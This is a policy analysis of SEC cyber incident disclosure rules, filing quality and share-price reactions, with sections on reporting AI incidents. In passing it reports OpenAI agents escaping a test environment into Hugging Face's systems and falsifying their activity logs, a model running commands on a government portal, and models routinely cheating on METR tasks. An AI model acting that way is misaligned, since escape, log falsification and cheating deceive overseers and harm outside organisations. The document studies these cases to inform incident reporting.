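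The 52% figure depends on a doubtful test. BreachRx looked for specifics about how each company was responding to its incident, found some in 48% of the filings and treated the other 52% as boilerplate. But the SEC does not ask companies to describe their response. Under this test, a company that described the stolen data precisely but did not mention its response could count as vague. Axios does not explain how BreachRx separated specific from generic wording. BreachRx also has a commercial interest in the result, since companies that think they report badly are more likely to buy its software.

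Paul Hastings (2024), a law firm that advises companies on cyber disclosure, found even fewer descriptions of impact in its sample. Morrison reports the figure as fewer than 10% of the 48 companies, which would be four at most, while IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* reports it as less than 10% of incidents.

Law firms that looked only at Item 1.05 filings found much higher shares:

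| Count | Sample | Share naming a material impact |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Hastings | 48 companies, 75 disclosures | Under 10% |
| BreachRx | 47 companies, 71 filings | 16.9% of filings |
| Debevoise, first filings only | 26 companies using Item 1.05 | 27% |
| Debevoise, including amendments | The same 26 companies | 35% |
| Greenberg Traurig | 15 companies using Item 1.05 since April 2024 | 40%, counting only financial impacts |

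Differences between the samples explain much of the gap. Hunton counted only 24 companies under Item 1.05 by 5 December 2024, so about half the companies in the two larger samples must have used another item, usually the voluntary Item 8.01. A company that voluntarily reports a minor incident has no material impact to describe. BreachRx also counted updates as separate filings, as Cybersecurity Dive noted, and an update announcing that systems are working again need not describe the damage again. The higher figures are therefore the fairer measure of disclosure under Item 1.05. Even so, about two-thirds of the companies that used the item for material incidents never named a material impact.

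### What ransomware victims told investors later

Annual reports are a better test of candour, because a company usually writes them months after an attack. *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore, 2025) covers 61 American public companies that a Temple University database listed as ransomware victims between 2018 and 2021. The database held 946 attacks, but most of the victims were private companies, public bodies or foreign firms that file no annual report with the SEC.

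Adams and Moore collected 314 of these companies' annual reports for 2018 to 2023. They used a program to extract every paragraph containing words such as "breach", "malware" or "phishing", then sorted 7,681 statements by hand into four categories: risks, measures to reduce those risks, responses to an actual incident, and damage from one. Two coders who worked separately on a sample of 595 statements reached a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

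All 61 companies had suffered a ransomware attack, according to the database. In their annual reports:

- 75% used the word "ransomware" at least once in the six years
- 55% described their response to an incident in the year of the attack
- 31% called the damage from an incident immaterial
- 23% (14 companies) gave a loss in dollars
- one company acknowledged that an incident was material

The quarter of companies that did not use the word "ransomware" may not have been hiding their attacks, since a company can write "cyber-attack" instead. In the year of the attack, 87% of all the attacked companies described some kind of damage from a cyber incident. The typical number of cyber statements in a report rose from 11 before the attacks to about 21 after them, but most of these were warnings about what might happen. After the attacks, 97% of companies warned of possible harm to their reputation,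 while 27% acknowledged having suffered any.

The best reports are far more specific than the worst. Sinclair, a television company, put the cost of a cyberattack in October 2021 at about $63 million in lost advertising and $11 million in other expenses. The clothing company Guess published almost the same sentence about investing in technology and "cyber security" every year from 2018 to 2023, and acknowledged only unspecified "damage or interruption" to its systems.

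Adams and Moore conclude that investors learn little from the label "immaterial". Among the 14 companies that gave a loss, the median was 0.49% of annual revenue for the six that called it immaterial and 0.81% for the other eight, a difference that could be due to chance. But with so few companies, the comparison could detect only a very large difference. Four of the eight lost more than 1% of revenue, compared with one of the six, which suggests that the label has some meaning. Amir, Levi and Livne found in their larger sample that attacks that companies called immaterial were milder.

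The study covers attacks from before Item 1.05 existed. It is useful mainly because it shows that companies often leave out the cost of an attack even when they have had months to work it out.

### Two filings compared

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (2025) filed one of the more specific Item 1.05 reports. The *Form 8-K* (2026) from Amgen, a large drug company, is much vaguer.

| The rule asks for | Coinbase, 15 May 2025 | Amgen, 31 July 2026 |
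|---|---|---|
| Nature | A criminal paid support staff outside the United States to copy customer data, then demanded money to keep it private | "Unauthorized activity" in cloud storage run by other companies, with no account of how the intruder got in |
| Scope | A list of the data taken, from identity documents to account balances, and an assurance that passwords and customers' funds were safe. No number of customers | Company data, patients' health information and "other information". No number of patients |
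| Timing | The demand arrived on 11 May. Staff had misused their access in "previous months" | Amgen found the activity "In July 2026" and judged it material on 29 July |
| Material impact | An estimated $180 million to $400 million for repairs and repayments to customers | No material financial impact expected, and no other material impact named |
| Information still missing | The full financial impact | The extent of the theft and its potential impact. Amgen promises to amend |

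Coinbase left gaps too. It did not disclose when the data leaked or how many staff took part, according to The Block's *Coinbase estimates $180M to $400M in costs tied to customer data breach*. The filing also omits the size of the ransom demand, which Fortune (2025) put at $20 million. An investor could still use the filing to estimate the damage.

Amgen said it considered the incident material because the intruder had taken a large volume of files that could contain sensitive information. It did not identify the harm that might follow, such as lawsuits or lost trust. SEC staff had rejected a similar approach from AT&T.

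Amgen knew more about the timing than it told investors. Its *Notice of Data Breach*, a letter to patients, says that the company discovered the incident on about 2 July and identified stolen files containing patients' information on 18 July. Amgen therefore took about 27 days from discovery to judge the incident material, including 11 days after it knew that patients' data had been stolen. Investors, who were told "In July 2026", could not calculate that delay or judge whether it was reasonable.

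The rule's wording makes such omissions easy. It requires the "material aspects" of timing without specifying which dates to report, and it focuses more on an incident's impact than on its details, as JD Supra noted. Even specialists can misstate the requirements. Greenberg Traurig lists stolen data and repair plans as mandatory contents, although the SEC dropped its proposal to require them in every filing.

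### What amendments add

Debevoise found that companies often used amendments to identify the data involved but seldom to report a material impact. Intruders had accessed or taken data at 20 of the 26 companies it counted. Six of the 20 identified the data in their first filing, nine did so in an amendment, and five never did. Seven of the 26 reported a material impact in their first filing, and only two more did so in an amendment.

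Some of the other 17 probably had no material impact to report, since many early filers used Item 1.05 as a precaution. Greenberg Traurig found that companies mostly used amendments to report that operations were back to normal and that no material impact had occurred or was likely. It also wrote that no amendment since April 2024 had confirmed a material impact. That seems to be wrong, since Debevoise describes a company that confirmed one in an amendment after May 2024, but such amendments are clearly rare.

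A series of amendments can also add very little. River Financial Corporation (2026), the parent of a bank, filed on 25 June after ransomware hit its servers. It reported that the intruder had entered about 16 June and that it had found the attack about three days later, according to a summary by edgar.tools. It had not determined whether a material impact was likely. On 6 July the company added that it had no evidence of any effect on accounts, and on 10 July it warned that more claims or lawsuits might follow. When it filed again on 30 July, it still had not determined the incident's "full nature, scope, and impact". *River Bank obtained assurances from the attackers* (Paganini, 2026) reported that by early August the company was saying the attackers had deleted the stolen data. It was relying on the attackers' assurances, which investors cannot check.

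Investors also cannot check whether amendments are on time, because companies do not disclose when they obtained the missing information, as Greenberg Traurig found.

### Why companies leave things out

The most innocent explanation is that companies do not yet know the answers. The nine companies that identified stolen data only in an amendment support this, as does River Financial, if its repeated statements were accurate. A company can go a long time without knowing its losses if nobody has to measure them. Adams and Moore found that nine of the 16 companies that discussed insurance in connection with an attack gave a loss in dollars, compared with five of the other 45. They suggest that making an insurance claim forces a company to add up its costs. But ignorance cannot explain why Amgen left out a discovery date it already had.

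Companies also fear lawsuits. Andy Lunsford, BreachRx's chief executive, told Axios that this fear is likely to make corporate lawyers resist giving details of an active incident. Michelle Reed, a lead author of the Paul Hastings report, emphasised a different legal risk in IT Brew. She said companies disclose incidents so that the SEC cannot accuse them of hiding anything, often on the basis of harms that are hard to quantify. Her explanation accounts well for early filings that named no material impact.

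The evidence on whether lawsuits discourage detailed disclosure is mixed. After Coinbase's filing, the law firm Hagens Berman began looking for investors and witnesses with a notice that put the number of affected customers at nearly 70,000. However, the firm was investigating Coinbase's earlier claims about the strength of its security, so a vaguer filing might not have prevented the investigation. In Adams and Moore's sample, 11 of the 26 companies that reported legal costs from an incident also gave a dollar loss, compared with three of the other 35. Legal trouble therefore did not make companies less forthcoming in their annual reports. Worse attacks probably led to both lawsuits and losses too large to leave out. Lawyers may have more influence in the first weeks, when a careless sentence could become evidence and the company has no settlement to account for. Vague wording is also safer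 if the SEC later decides that a filing was misleading.

The remaining explanation for vague reports is that details help attackers. Haapamäki and Sihvonen argue in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* that a company may describe its defences in general terms as a sensible precaution, not necessarily because it is badly managed. They measured the length, repetition and specificity of 3,440 cybersecurity sections in annual reports from 2024. Exposure to lawsuits was among the factors associated with how companies wrote these sections, but past incidents and known weaknesses in computer systems were not. If companies were vague mainly to protect themselves from attackers, those with past incidents or known weaknesses should have written differently. However, the sections cover general precautions, so this is only indirect evidence about incident reports.

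Item 1.05 already lets companies leave out an unrepaired flaw, which makes sense for security, but security is a poor reason to leave out the number of patients affected or the date of discovery. Commissioner Peirce warned that cost estimates could help an extortionist set a ransom, a reasonable worry for a company still negotiating. Coinbase published its cost estimate while refusing to pay a ransom. None of the 26 companies in Debevoise's count disclosed paying one.

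### Speed against detail

Early filers reported so quickly that they had not analysed the financial damage, according to Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024). Bloomberg Law found that companies reported quickly but disclosed only the bare minimum, and Bell's doctoral thesis found that filings became shorter and less specific after the rule took effect. Greenberg Traurig's comparison found that later filings gave more detail about affected systems and data but took longer to arrive. That difference is consistent with a trade-off between speed and detail, although the SEC staff's statement of May 2024 also changed which incidents companies filed under Item 1.05.

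Faster reporting means less detail about some facts but not others. Coinbase filed four days after the extortion email and still gave a detailed account, helped by its earlier discovery that support staff were misusing their access. Amgen filed 29 days after discovery and wrote much less. A company cannot know the final cost of an attack within a week, but it knows the date it noticed the intruder from the first day. A short deadline is therefore a much better reason for omitting a cost estimate than for omitting that date.

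Companies can also keep postponing their answer to a general question about "material impact". They had something to add in amendments when the question had a definite answer, such as which data the intruder took.

### How little an AI report must contain

The California, New York and Illinois laws require less than Item 1.05 does. If the Hugging Face breach had been reportable under California's SB 53, a two-sentence report could have satisfied the law. The first sentence would have given the date and stated that OpenAI's agents had left a test environment and entered another company's systems. The second would have explained why the incident qualified.

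Arnold and Llerena list what a government would need to know to judge how worrying the breach was. Their questions, some of which come from the AI researcher Stephen Casper, include:

- How hard was the test environment to escape, and had OpenAI secured it properly?
- What instructions and incentives did the agents have?
- How did the models' safeguards differ from those in public products?
- How did OpenAI detect the breach, and how long did it take to detect and stop it?
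- Had OpenAI seen similar incidents before?
- How soon did it tell the organisations affected?
- Is any of the harm continuing?
- When will OpenAI restart the tests, and with what protection?

The answers could completely change what the incident means. Arnold and Llerena write that the agents got onto the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, which suggests considerable skill. If the environment was otherwise badly secured, the breach is also evidence of carelessness at OpenAI. If the agents' instructions strongly pressured them to succeed at any cost, the same behaviour may be less likely in ordinary use. The question about earlier incidents matters because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had reported a few months before that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

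SB 53 requires none of these answers. The root-cause analysis in the EU's Code of Practice would provide many of them. No fixed list will anticipate every incident, so Arnold and Llerena also propose letting agencies revise the required contents by regulation and investigate after a serious event.

### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October 2026. They are public, unlike the confidential reports that SB 53 requires, and they include incidents that no American law obliged OpenAI to report. They record behaviour that did little or no harm to outsiders. Item 1.05 filings contain no equivalent record because they cover only incidents that matter to investors.

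OpenAI's accounts are also weaker than Item 1.05 filings because OpenAI decides what to include and whether to correct them, while the SEC sets the subjects a company must cover and requires amendments. Corrections matter here because OpenAI's two accounts of the Medicare breach appear to conflict.

Readers cannot tell from the number 19 how often OpenAI's agents misbehave without knowing how many runs OpenAI searched, how it searched them and how many suspicious cases it decided not to publish. They also cannot use the number to compare developers. Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less, which gives developers a reason to publish fewer cases.

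### A standard form

A common form would make reports easier to compare. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended a standardised set of information for AI incidents, with adjustments for different sectors. It based this partly on American healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. CSET also suggested collecting some technical information automatically, which would make reports depend less on the developer's summary. It left the exact contents of the form to a later paper.

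The cyber filings offer some guidance on what to put in it. A form for AI incidents should ask specific questions and expect each answer only once the developer could reasonably have it:

| Question | When the developer should be able to answer |
|---|---|
| What task did the model have, and which safeguards were off? | In the first notice, from its own records |
| Which outside organisations did the model reach, and has the developer told them? | In the first notice for those already known, with later additions |
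| How did the model get past its restrictions? | In the full report |
| Has the developer found similar incidents, and how many runs did it search? | In the full report |
| What harm did outsiders suffer? | In the full report, with updates as the victims investigate |

The developer should have to fill in every field with an answer, "not yet known", or "withheld" and a reason. Under Item 1.05, a company that leaves out a technical detail for security reasons does not have to say that it has done so. With separate labels, an official could set a deadline for the unknown answers and challenge weak reasons for withholding. A developer that wrote "not yet known" when the answer was already in its emails would be making a false statement, which is much easier to prove than excessive vagueness.

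## How share prices respond

The SEC wanted companies to report cyber incidents quickly so that investors could price their shares correctly. If the reports contain new information, share prices should move when the reports are published. A fall in price could also lead executives to spend more on security, or to avoid disclosing later incidents.

### How an event study works

A share can fall on the day of a cyber filing because the whole market fell. Researchers therefore estimate how the share would have moved without the filing and compare that with how it actually moved.

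The estimate usually comes from a market model. The researcher takes a period before the event, often several months, and fits a straight line between the share's daily returns (its percentage changes in price) and the market's:

expected return = α + β × market return

Beta (β) measures how strongly the share moves with the market. If beta is 1.2, the share tends to rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. Alpha (α) is the share's average return on days when the market is flat, and is usually close to zero. The researcher then calculates:

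abnormal return = actual return − expected return

cumulative abnormal return = the sum of the abnormal returns over a window of days

The window often opens the day before the announcement, in case the news leaked. Here is an invented example with an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.2:

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filing | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
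| Filing | −1.0% | −1.2% | −4.0% | −2.8% |
| After the filing | +1.0% | +1.2% | +0.7% | −0.5% |
| Sum | +0.5% | +0.6% | −2.9% | −3.5% |

The share fell 2.9%, but it should have risen 0.6% with the market, so the cumulative abnormal return is −3.5%.

One company proves little, because shares move by several per cent for all sorts of reasons. Researchers average the result over many companies and test whether the average differs from zero:

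t = average ÷ (s ÷ √N)

N is the number of events and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the results vary. The part in brackets is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average. With about 50 events and no true effect, chance would produce a t value below −1.7 less than 5% of the time.

The method suits Form 8-K because each filing has an exact date. *Investor Reaction to Financial Disclosures Across Topics* (2018) used it to find out which subjects in these filings move prices.

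### Block's study of Item 1.05

*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) covers 54 Item 1.05 filings that 36 companies had made by November 2025. For each filing, it measures the change in share price from the close on the day before to the close five trading days after. Prices fell by an average of 3.07%, with a standard deviation of 9.36%.

Readers can check the t value of −2.41 that Block reports. Dividing the standard deviation, 9.36, by the square root of the sample size, 54, gives a standard error of 1.274, and dividing the average, −3.07, by 1.274 gives −2.41. If the filings had no effect, a result this low would occur about 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −5.6% to −0.5%, so the true average loss could be serious or trivial.

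Company size made a large difference. Shares fell by an average of 7.49% after the 24 filings by companies worth less than $2 billion, but rose by an average of 0.43% after the 29 filings by larger companies. Technology companies and companies with a high beta did no worse than others.

Block used raw returns, so the 3.07% includes market-wide movements in those weeks. Block also counted repeat filings as separate incidents, and listed UnitedHealth, Key Tronic and First American as having the most, with three each. But UnitedHealth's three filings all concern the February 2024 ransomware attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare.

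Ostertág and Stanek's *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices* lists 48 filings by 34 companies. All 14 repeat filings are either amendments or carry the same date as the company's first report. UnitedHealth, for example, filed in February, March and April 2024, and all three documents carry the date 21 February 2024. Key Tronic's three filings also share a date.

Counting each company once would leave Block with 36 observations. If the average and the standard deviation stayed the same, t would weaken to −1.97 but remain below −1.7. They would probably change, though. Most amendments contain little new information for investors, so including them may have diluted the reaction to the first filings.

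### Other measurements

Ostertág and Stanek avoid the first of Block's problems by comparing each share with a fund that tracks large companies in the same sector, using filings from December 2023 to June 2025. (Their printed formula subtracts the share's return from the fund's, but their results only make sense the other way round.) Over the first five days, the adjustment only changed the average fall from 3.09% to 3.12%, so Block's use of raw returns is probably a minor fault.

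An earlier count by FGS Global, a communications firm, covers 43 companies that disclosed a cyber incident on Form 8-K between December 2023 and September 2024. Intelligize summarises it in *Cyber Disclosure Rules Yet to Cause Market Declines Once Feared*.

| Source | Average change in share price | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FGS Global, in Intelligize | −0.7% after one trading day, −2.1% after a week | Not stated |
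| Block | −3.07% by five trading days after the filing | None |
| Ostertág and Stanek | −3.12% after 5 calendar days, −4.93% after 10, −4.20% after 20 | Sector fund |

Intelligize calls the losses minimal, while Block calls the decline statistically significant, yet their weekly figures differ by only one percentage point. A 2.1% fall takes $210 million off the value of a $10 billion company, which is small only compared with the collapse that business groups had feared. Responses also varied widely around the average. Shares in sixteen of FGS Global's 43 companies rose by more than 0.5%, while V.F. Corporation's fell 7.78% in one day after it announced its attack in the last shopping week before Christmas.

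Ostertág and Stanek probably miss that drop because they start from the closing price on the filing date. They give that date for V.F. as Monday 18 December, and investors had already had a day to sell by the close. Their method understates the reaction whenever a company files before or during trading.

A few companies in trouble can also distort such a small sample. Shares in Meta Materials, which soon went bankrupt, fell nearly 62% on the eighth day after its filing, for reasons that Ostertág and Stanek do not link directly to the cyber incident. After four filings by industrial companies, shares fell by an average of 20.38% against their sector in five days. The average fall after the other 44 filings was about 1.6%, half the average for all 48. The large effect Block found for small companies may have a similar cause, since struggling companies are often small and their shares swing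 widely. Publishing medians would have limited the influence of these extreme cases.

Results over longer periods are even weaker. Ostertág and Stanek's figures imply a t value of −2.59 after five days but only −1.63 after 20, because unrelated news has had more time to move the shares. So we can't tell whether prices recover within a month.

Ostertág and Stanek also used a small language model to grade the severity of each incident from the text of the filing. Shares rose by an average of 2.35% in the five days after the three filings it graded "High", and fell after those it graded "Moderate" or "Low". Three filings are too few to support a conclusion, but many of the filings are so vague that investors would struggle to price severity from them.

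### Why the statistics remain in dispute

The usual test assumes that events are independent. If hackers attack two banks in the same week and bank shares then fall for another reason, the researcher counts that fall twice. Share prices also tend to swing more after an incident, so a test based on how much they varied in a quiet period will make the result look more certain than it is.

Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues corrected for both problems in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, using incidents that newswires reported between 2012 and 2022. They found an average abnormal return of −0.89%, which was highly significant in the ordinary test but not after the corrections. Losses were concentrated in data breaches, where they averaged 1.3%, and in healthcare, where they averaged 5.2%. Ransomware had no significant effect.

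The correction for related events multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (N − 1) × ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the events' returns. For Block's 54 filings, a correlation of only 0.02 would multiply the standard error by 1.44 and change t from −2.41 to −1.68, which is of borderline significance. The actual correlation may be lower, because the filings are spread over almost two years and few of the windows overlap. Block's test also measures variation during the events, so it avoids the second problem.

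On this evidence, Item 1.05 filings seem to lower share prices by perhaps 1% to 3% on average in the first week, mainly at smaller companies. The rule may have strengthened reactions, since *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* found a larger response to Form 8-K filings than to other breach disclosures.

### Lasting costs behind small price falls

A small fall in share price does not mean that an attack did little damage. In *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026) matched the American public companies hit by 338 attacks with similar companies in the same industries, and compared their accounts from four quarters before each attack to four quarters after it.

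On average, attacked companies spent more on operations and equipment, took on more liabilities and earned less, and the effects persisted. After data breaches, companies mostly borrowed and invested to repair and upgrade their systems. Ransomware interrupted business and reduced earnings without a comparable increase in investment.

Maréchal and colleagues found that ransomware had no clear effect on share prices, but the attacks may still have been costly, because a share price reflects many years of expected profits. If a company is worth 20 times its annual profit and an attack wipes out a fifth of one year's profit, the company loses 1% of its value. Ordinary price movements could easily hide that loss, even though the same money might have paid for a much larger security team.

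### Annual disclosures and European reports

The SEC's 2023 rule also requires companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk. Haapamäki and Sihvonen tested whether investors reacted to these new sections in 1,204 annual reports from 2024, excluding very cheap shares and reports published around earnings announcements. They measured how far each share price moved relative to the market over three days, in either direction, and any unusual trading volume. Neither measure was significantly related to how long, repetitive or specific the cyber section was.

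Analysts showed no clear reaction either. Haapamäki and Sihvonen compared earnings calls at 345 American and foreign companies before and after the rule took effect, and found no significant increase in cyber discussion at the American ones. Investors did not download an amendment significantly more often when it supplied a missing cyber section, but only 11 amendments did so.

The paper's price test can detect whether share prices react more to specific sections than to vague ones, but it would miss a reaction common to all the reports. Still, the results fit the paper's explanation that investors see the annual sections as routine compliance and pay attention to incident reports instead.

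European rules are harder to study this way because an event study needs a date on which investors learn the news, and a confidential report under the GDPR or NIS2 does not provide one. A researcher could use the dates of fines or press reports, but would then measure the reaction to the fine or article, often long after the incident.

### Better security or more silence

Investors may sell after a filing because they expect the incident to cost money or because they think less of the managers. The D&O Diary, a blog about the liability of directors and officers, argues that an incident can reveal poor controls and oversight, so a fall in price may partly reflect doubts about management's credibility. Some investors may overreact to a vague warning, as Commissioner Peirce feared, in which case disclosure lowers the share price more than the incident justifies.

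The cause matters because a company that stays silent can avoid some of these losses but only postpone others. If it loses customers and pays for repairs, the cost will eventually appear in its accounts, whether or not it files a report. But it can avoid an overreaction by investors, or doubts about its managers, if nobody ever finds out about the incident.

Suppose disclosing an attack would cut the value of a $10 billion company by 3%, or $300 million. Better security that lowered the yearly chance of such an attack from 5% to 3% would save shareholders an average of $6 million a year, so the company would have a reason to spend up to that amount on it each year. But once an attack has happened, the managers may compare the $300 million with the cost of being caught hiding it. If being caught would cost $600 million, hiding the attack costs less on average whenever the chance of being caught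 is below one half.

A larger fall in share price after disclosure therefore gives managers more reason both to prevent attacks and to hide them. It improves security without encouraging concealment only if hidden attacks usually come out and cost the company more when they do. In Amir, Levi and Livne's study, prices did fall further after withheld attacks than after disclosed ones, but the withheld attacks were probably worse. Shares of the larger companies in Block's sample rose slightly on average, so the market gave their managers little reason to improve security or conceal attacks.

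### Which AI developers have a share price

Investors can discipline an AI developer through its share price only if the developer or its parent company is publicly traded. Two more developers met that condition in 2026. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, raised a record $75 billion when it went public in June, and Anthropic broke that record with $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic trades on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026).

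| Developer | Listed in December 2026? | Must file Form 8-K? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Yes, since June 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, since November 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | No |

In June, OpenAI confidentially sent the SEC draft paperwork for a listing (ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but a draft does not oblige a company to file Form 8-K. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not rush to list (Estrada's *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

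The developer behind the Hugging Face, Medicare and DseWiki incidents therefore had no share price that could fall in response, and Item 1.05 did not require it to tell investors anything.

### Whether harm to outsiders is material

Item 1.05 would not necessarily have covered those incidents even if OpenAI had been a listed company. Under the SEC's definition, an incident must jeopardise the company's own information systems or the data in them. When OpenAI's model ran commands on the Medicare portal, the systems at risk belonged to the Australian government. The Hugging Face breach fits the definition better, because the agents falsified some of their own activity logs, which damaged the integrity of OpenAI's data. A listed developer could reasonably decide that Item 1.05 did not cover an incident like the Medicare one, even if investors cared a great deal about it, but could still disclose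 it voluntarily under Item 8.01.

Materiality is another obstacle. If an incident costs outsiders $100 million, a company worth $2 trillion would lose only 0.005% of its value even if it had to pay for all of it. But uncertain consequences count too. Suppose an incident creates a 5% chance that regulators will force the developer to withdraw its main AI model. The expected loss is 0.5% of the company's value if the model accounts for a tenth of that value, and 4.5% if it accounts for nine-tenths. The same incident could therefore be immaterial at a company like Alphabet, which has a large advertising business, but material at Anthropic.

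The victim of an AI incident may have a clearer duty to report it than the AI's developer. If an AI agent steals customer records from a small listed company, that company may have to file under Item 1.05 even if the developer does not. Block's figures also show that share prices fall further at small companies, so the victim's share price could fall while the developer's does not.

### What moved AI shares in 2026

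The clearest movement in Anthropic's share price during its first weeks on the market was a rise. The shares began at $83 and fell into the $70s, then reached $107 on 30 November amid rumours of a breakthrough in encryption (Tangermann, *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, 2026). They rose 15.86% that day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Didn't Crack Encryption. The NSA's 'Immediately' Rests on a Secret* (2026), which notes that Anthropic itself called the attack it had found "not practical". On 3 December the shares hit a record of $123.18, while US agencies said recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026).

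That news was about a capability, not an incident, and other factors may have contributed. Still, it suggests that investors can welcome evidence of a powerful model even when it worries security officials. They might react to some incidents the same way. If an agent escapes a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, the escape shows both weak containment and impressive skill, and shareholders may care more about the skill.

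The evidence for OpenAI is only indirect. In June, reports that it might delay its listing lowered the share price of SoftBank, one of its large investors (Dina, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, 2026), so a serious incident could also affect the stock market through its investors' shares. OpenAI also cut the valuation it was seeking from private investors by 11%, from at least $1.4 trillion in September to $1.25 trillion by December, after interest fell short of expectations. The incidents may have contributed to the cut, but so could doubts about its growth or its competitors.

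Even for a listed developer, the effect of one incident would be hard to detect. Suppose a company's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, or about 2.6% over three days. A fall would have to exceed roughly 4.3% before a researcher could distinguish it from ordinary movement at the 5% level. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is a loss of $43 billion in market value. Studies of cyber filings address this problem by averaging dozens of incidents at dozens of companies, but collecting enough AI incidents from five listed developers will take years. The confidential reports under the state AI laws will not speed this up, because investors cannot see them.

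## Confidential reports to regulators

American banks want reports of cyber incidents to be confidential, as AI developers' reports are under the state AI laws. In May 2025, five trade associations petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, so that a breached bank would tell its regulators promptly and its investors later, without a fixed deadline. Banks know confidential reporting well from long experience, but they would also benefit from having to publish less.

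### The banks' objections

According to freewritings.law, the petition objected that Item 1.05 conflicts with confidential reporting duties, allows delay too rarely, produces too many reports, gives criminals leverage, creates problems with insurance and liability, and discourages frank communication inside and between companies. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter the same five associations sent the SEC in April, set out the argument in more detail.

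According to the letter, the four-day limit gives a bank and agencies such as CISA less time to study an attack and warn other firms before the attackers learn they have been noticed. Once the filing is public, other criminals might also attack the company while its defenders are busy. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported mandatory incident reporting, said in American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* that calling the filing a roadmap for attackers "is a stretch", because the SEC does not ask which flaw the intruders used or how they got in. Anjelica Dortch of the Independent Community Bankers of America replied that even a filing without technical detail could prompt AI systems to scan the bank that published it.

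American Banker contrasted Dortch's argument with a Google study from January 2025 and a British government assessment from 2024, which found that AI mostly sped up familiar methods of attack. Both are out of date. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to attack it. But more capable AI does not clearly strengthen the banks' case, since an attacker who can easily scan every bank in the country has less need for a list of those that have already been breached. The banks' letter gives no example of a criminal who used a filing to choose a target. Bank regulators could test whether criminals do this by comparing how often banks suffered a second attack after a public filing and after a confidential report.

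The argument about lawsuits is stronger. If a company sells new securities using documents that incorporate an Item 1.05 report, buyers can sue over a false statement in the report without proving intent to deceive. Early reports often need correcting. The letter adds that an insurer could refuse to pay by arguing that a premature filing shows the company already knew of the risk. Repeal would remove only some of this exposure, because state laws would still require companies to notify customers whose data was stolen, and those notices also lead to lawsuits.

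The letter also objects that companies must consult lawyers and insurers while still fighting the attack, and that a government shutdown could hold up a request for a national security delay. It does not estimate how many hours the people repairing the systems spend on the filing.

A larger weakness of the banks' proposal is that repeal would apply to every listed company, but the confidential system that is supposed to make public filings unnecessary exists mainly for banks and a few other regulated industries. Financial institutions have at least ten confidential federal reporting duties by the letter's count, while a listed clothing company may have none. If Item 1.05 were repealed, a ransomware attack that closed such a company's warehouses without exposing personal data might not be reported to any authority.

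### The gang that reported its victim

In November 2023 the ransomware group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, said it had stolen data from MeridianLink, which sells software to banks and credit unions. When MeridianLink did not pay, the group submitted a complaint to the SEC accusing the company of failing to disclose a material breach within four business days, and published screenshots of the complaint. MeridianLink said it had found no evidence that the intruders had reached its main production systems.

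The accusation had no legal basis, because Item 1.05 did not yet bind any company. But the tactic has continued in another form. Erez Liebermann, a partner at Debevoise and a former SEC enforcement official, told American Banker that attackers had mentioned the SEC's requirements when negotiating with victims. Liebermann defends companies in these cases, and his firm helped prepare a separate letter calling for repeal.

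Confidential reporting would not end this kind of blackmail. A gang can report its victim to a European privacy regulator as easily as to the SEC, and the threat works wherever late reporting is penalized. A company that has already reported on time has little to fear from either complaint. But confidential reporting does avoid a problem with public filing that Liebermann also described. The extortionist learns from a public filing that the company considers the theft material, and so perhaps worth a larger ransom.

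### What investors and customers would lose

Dalton accepts that the banks are drawing a principled distinction. The same associations want Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share technical warnings with the government and each other. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that the latest extension ran to 30 September 2026 and that in early November business groups were asking for ten more years. But Dalton objects that the banks treat private sharing as a substitute for public disclosure, when the two serve different purposes. Without filings, he argues, the public could not see how often attacks happen or how bad they are, and markets could not judge how well a company manages the risk.

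The evidence on share prices gives him some support. Prices tend to fall after Item 1.05 filings, so investors learn something from them. Repeal would probably make investors wait longer, since companies often took weeks or months to disclose incidents under the rules that the banks want to restore and have usually taken days under Item 1.05.

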